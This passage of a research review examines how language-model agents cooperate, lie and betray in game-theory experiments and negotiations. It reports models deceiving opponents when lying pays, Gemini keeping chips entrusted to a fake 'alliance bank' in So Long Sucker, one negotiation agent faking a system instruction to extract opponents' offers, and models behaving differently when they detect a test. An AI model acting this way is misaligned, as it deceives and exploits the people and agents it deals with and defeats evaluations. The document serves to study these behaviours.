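|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
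| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The agents' ranking under repetition is similar to their ranking under mediators and under contracts, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in both cases (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). Between repetition, where partners are fixed, and reputation, where they change, the correlation is −0.71, and the agent that earned the most under repetition earned the least under reputation.

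These correlations are only suggestive. Ranking six agents at random would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.83, in either direction, about 6% of the time, and two of these agents are the same model. Under repetition and reputation, most gaps between agents are no larger than the reported margins of error.

GPT-4o illustrates why a single trait of cooperativeness doesn't fit the results. Without an added rule, it was the only agent that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it. Yet it did worst under mediators, where an agent usually had good reason to delegate. It sometimes correctly identified the dominant choice in its reasoning, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation in a single round may have come from the same poor judgement rather than concern for its partner.

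Behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't fully carry over to the other games, even when the rule stayed the same. The agents did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because the models' training text contains so much about it. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, even with fixed partners. A model that never defects first in one game, and so looks nice in Axelrod's sense, may therefore do so in another.

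Reputation produced the strangest results. The agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also did better when the chance of another round was lower, even though that gave them less reason to protect a good record. But Duffy and Ochs's students also rarely cooperated with changing partners when they could see each partner's last move, so this weakness isn't necessarily unique to language models.

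CoopEval is a limited test of whether behaviour carries over to other incentives. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of agents, game and rule only three times, so they rely on averages over many combinations. The agents saw only three rounds of history. Those moves were always reported correctly, and contracts were enforced automatically, so the benchmark can't show how the same agents would behave if they could hide a defection.

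*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) varied the players' goal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while keeping the standard payoffs. Each game used six copies of one small open model. In one condition, each copy played for its own score. In another, the copies formed two teams and met only their rivals. In a third, they met both teammates and rivals, and had to pursue a high score for themselves and for their team. Two of the three models tested cooperated most in the third condition, including in first rounds, when they didn't know who their opponent was.

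The third condition also changed the game. Two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect. If they care only about the team's score, cooperation is their dominant move and there is no dilemma. A higher cooperation rate in this condition may therefore mean that the models followed the new instructions, rather than that they were more willing to cooperate against their own interests.

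### Lying and betrayal when they pay

A player that keeps its word in one game may not do so in another that rewards lying. Taylor and Bergen tested eight language models from 2024 or earlier, mainly in Matching Pennies. In this game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so neither wants the other to know its choice. The model chose A or B and wrote a message to the other player, who then chose. Taylor and Bergen prompted the model to earn as many points as possible and didn't mention lying.

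In a second condition, the other player had already chosen, so the message couldn't affect the result. In a third, the original order applied, but the prompt reminded the model that lying is morally wrong. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it indicated one choice when the model had made the other, whatever the reason. They ran each condition 144 times:

| Model | Deceptive messages when they could influence the other player | When the other player had already chosen | With a reminder that lying is wrong |
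|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 | 58 |

Overall, 19% of messages were deceptive when they could influence the other player, compared with 4% when they couldn't. The difference was significant for five of the models. GPT-4 Turbo was deceptive only when its messages could influence the other player, so a test without that incentive would have missed its deception.

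Other results fit the incentives less well. When the models played three games in a row, they lied in 16% of first games but only 5% of third games. A player who was honest only to protect its reputation would lie more in the third game, after which its reputation no longer matters. The models also lied in the Stag Hunt, where a player whose promise to cooperate is believed does best by keeping it. In 164 of the 172 deceptive messages there, a model indicated that it would cooperate when it had chosen the safe option.

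Taylor and Bergen suggest that better reasoning may come with less honesty, but their evidence is thin. They compared seven models' scores on a mathematics test with three measures of how much each model's lying responded to the incentives, and only one correlation was significant.

More recent models have played So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players can form alliances but must eventually betray their allies to win. In an informal experiment in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 162 games, including 16 in which all four players were copies of Gemini.

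In short games, where each player started with three chips, GPT-OSS won 67% of the time and Gemini 9%. With seven chips each, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%. Gemini repeatedly offered to look after other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank", then kept them. Against copies of itself, it never proposed the bank and instead arranged for the players to take turns.

Anyone judging by short games alone would have picked the wrong model as the most dangerous. Games between copies of Gemini would not have revealed its main trick, and neither would Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, in which Gemini 3 Flash often cooperated.

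The experiment is weaker evidence that Gemini treats its equals fairly. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four identical players would do so on average however badly they treated each other. Gemini's other opponents may also have been easy to fool. One person who played against Kimi reported that it kept losing track of who had which chips. A match against a different model of similar strength would help show whether Gemini spares strong players or only copies of itself.

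### Training in one game and testing in another

Researchers can test for transfer more directly by training a model in the repeated game and then changing the game. Tennant and colleagues did this using rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward, for example, might be the two players' combined score, while a rule-based one might penalise a player for defecting against a cooperator. What the models learned carried over to other simple games with two moves and a payoff table.

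*MoralReason* (2025) acknowledges this result but argues that the training and test games were too alike to prove that the models had learned a general principle. It also objects that the training rewarded only the final choice, so it is hard to tell how the models reached it.

Changing the payoffs could answer part of this objection. With the standard payoffs, a model that maximises the combined score will cooperate with a cooperator, because that produces 6 points in total instead of 5. A model that has only learned to choose whatever looks like cooperation will do the same. But if T is 7, exploiting a cooperator produces 7 points in total. The first model should now defect and the second should still cooperate, so the game would show which of the two the training had produced.

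*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on examples from a single game, a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after the other. Some examples showed the choices of a self-interested player, and others the choices of *homo moralis*, a theoretical player who also considers what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

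Suppose *homo moralis* gives a weight of κ to the payoff it would get if both players made the same choice as it does, and a weight of 1 − κ to its actual payoff. In an ordinary round with the standard payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 points to it, and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so it cooperates if κ is above one half. Since the preference is a formula, researchers can calculate what *homo moralis* would choose in any other game and check whether a trained model makes the same choices.

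Successful transfer isn't always desirable. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites research showing that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit. A model that learned to cooperate by playing with partners who always reciprocated would be easy to exploit in a game where some partners don't.

### Do nice agents also win negotiations?

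The largest study to claim a parallel with Axelrod's results used negotiations instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth, such as being friendly and sympathetic, and for dominance, such as being firm and forceful. The final paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

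Warm agents earned more points overall, but only because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations, averaging 5 points per deal, and a dominant one reaches a deal in 60%, averaging 7. The warm agent then averages 4.5 points per negotiation and the dominant one 4.2.

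In an MIT Sloan press release (2026), Vaccaro compares this with the success of "nice" strategies in Axelrod's tournaments. The results are alike but have different causes. Nice programs did well because their partners could reward cooperation in later rounds. In this competition, each negotiation stood alone, so a partner could punish a ruthless agent only by walking away. Players in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma cannot walk away.

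Niceness in Axelrod's sense is also different from warmth, because it describes a program's moves rather than its tone. One successful negotiator, "Therapist 2.0", was warm but not nice in this sense. It had instructions to put rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

Another agent tricked its opponents into revealing their best offers by sending what looked like a system instruction and promising that it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best at claiming value for itself, but its opponents rated it very poorly, which lowered its final ranking because the competition also counted how satisfied the other side was. If it had met the same opponents again and they had remembered it, the trick might have hurt it more.

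The competition can't show how much difference warmth itself makes, since people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The same agents also didn't play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so we can't tell whether the ones that would have cooperated in it were the ones that reached deals.

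### The case against another round of Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published in November 2025, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to help predict how advanced AI agents will behave. She gives several reasons:

- The games are too simple for their results to generalise to complex settings. More complex games are harder to interpret, because cooperation becomes difficult to separate from general reasoning ability.
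- Models respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs. Tilli cites a 2023 paper by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, who compared the effects of a game's structure with those of the story around it.
- Models have probably read about the classic games during training, and may behave differently in less familiar situations.
- Current models don't pursue goals very strategically, so they may cooperate simply because they haven't noticed a chance to gain by defecting. Researchers could mistake this for safe behaviour.
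- Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, and an artificial game is easy to recognise as a test.

Taylor and Bergen's own results support the point that how often a model lies in a Prisoner's Dilemma can depend on the wording, so no single figure can be treated as its rate of lying in the game. They ran one version with the choices called A and B, and another with the same payoffs but the choices called "cooperate" and "defect". Changing the names from A and B to "cooperate" and "defect" raised the share of deceptive messages from 6% to 42% for Claude Haiku and from 30% to 71% for Claude Opus. It lowered the share from 13% to 3% for Mixtral and made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet.

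But researchers could detect this effect only because the game was simple enough to hold everything else constant. The same is true of Taylor and Bergen's change in the order of moves and of the differences between rules in CoopEval. Tilli's objections are strongest against using a single cooperation rate to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and weaker against an experiment that changes one condition and measures the difference.

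Even a controlled comparison can mislead if changing a rule also changes the prompt's wording. For example, the random-ending prompt in Zheng and colleagues' study raised cooperation even in a single round. The contracts in CoopEval might likewise have encouraged cooperation partly because the prompt mentioned agreements. Researchers could check this by describing a contract in full but setting its penalty to zero. Any increase in cooperation would then come from the description alone.

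Familiarity with the game is harder to rule out. Tewolde and colleagues' agents did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as one would expect if training text had helped them. Taylor and Bergen argue that models are less likely to have seen their version, because it adds messages and a particular order of moves, but they accept that the basic games are probably in the training data. New payoffs and neutral labels make familiarity less of a problem, though a model may still recognise the structure.

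The objection about strategic ability applies to GPT-4o, which sometimes identified the dominant choice and then chose at random. It applies less to the newer models in CoopEval, which almost always defected in single rounds and cooperated much more when the rules made it worthwhile. As models improve, researchers have less reason to fear that cooperation is just a mistake, but a capable model may also be better at recognising a test.

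A controlled comparison doesn't solve that last problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of being watched, it may do so under every rule in the experiment. The comparison would then show how the rules affect the model when it detects a test, and might do little to help predict its behaviour in actual use.

Tilli proposes measuring separate properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, can judge whether others are trustworthy, or is easy to exploit. Researchers could test each property in many different tasks, some of them harder to recognise as tests, and separately study how it affects interactions between agents. This should give more reliable results than one game, because an effect of wording in one task is unlikely to recur in all of them.

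Researchers who measure an agent's properties still have to test whether those properties carry over to new settings. An agent that keeps its commitments in twenty tasks may break them in the twenty-first, and Tilli notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, as Gemini seems to have done in So Long Sucker. She therefore thinks simulated dilemmas are still useful for checking whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. For example, researchers could measure how reliably several models keep promises, use the results to predict which pairs will cooperate without a contract, and then have the models play.
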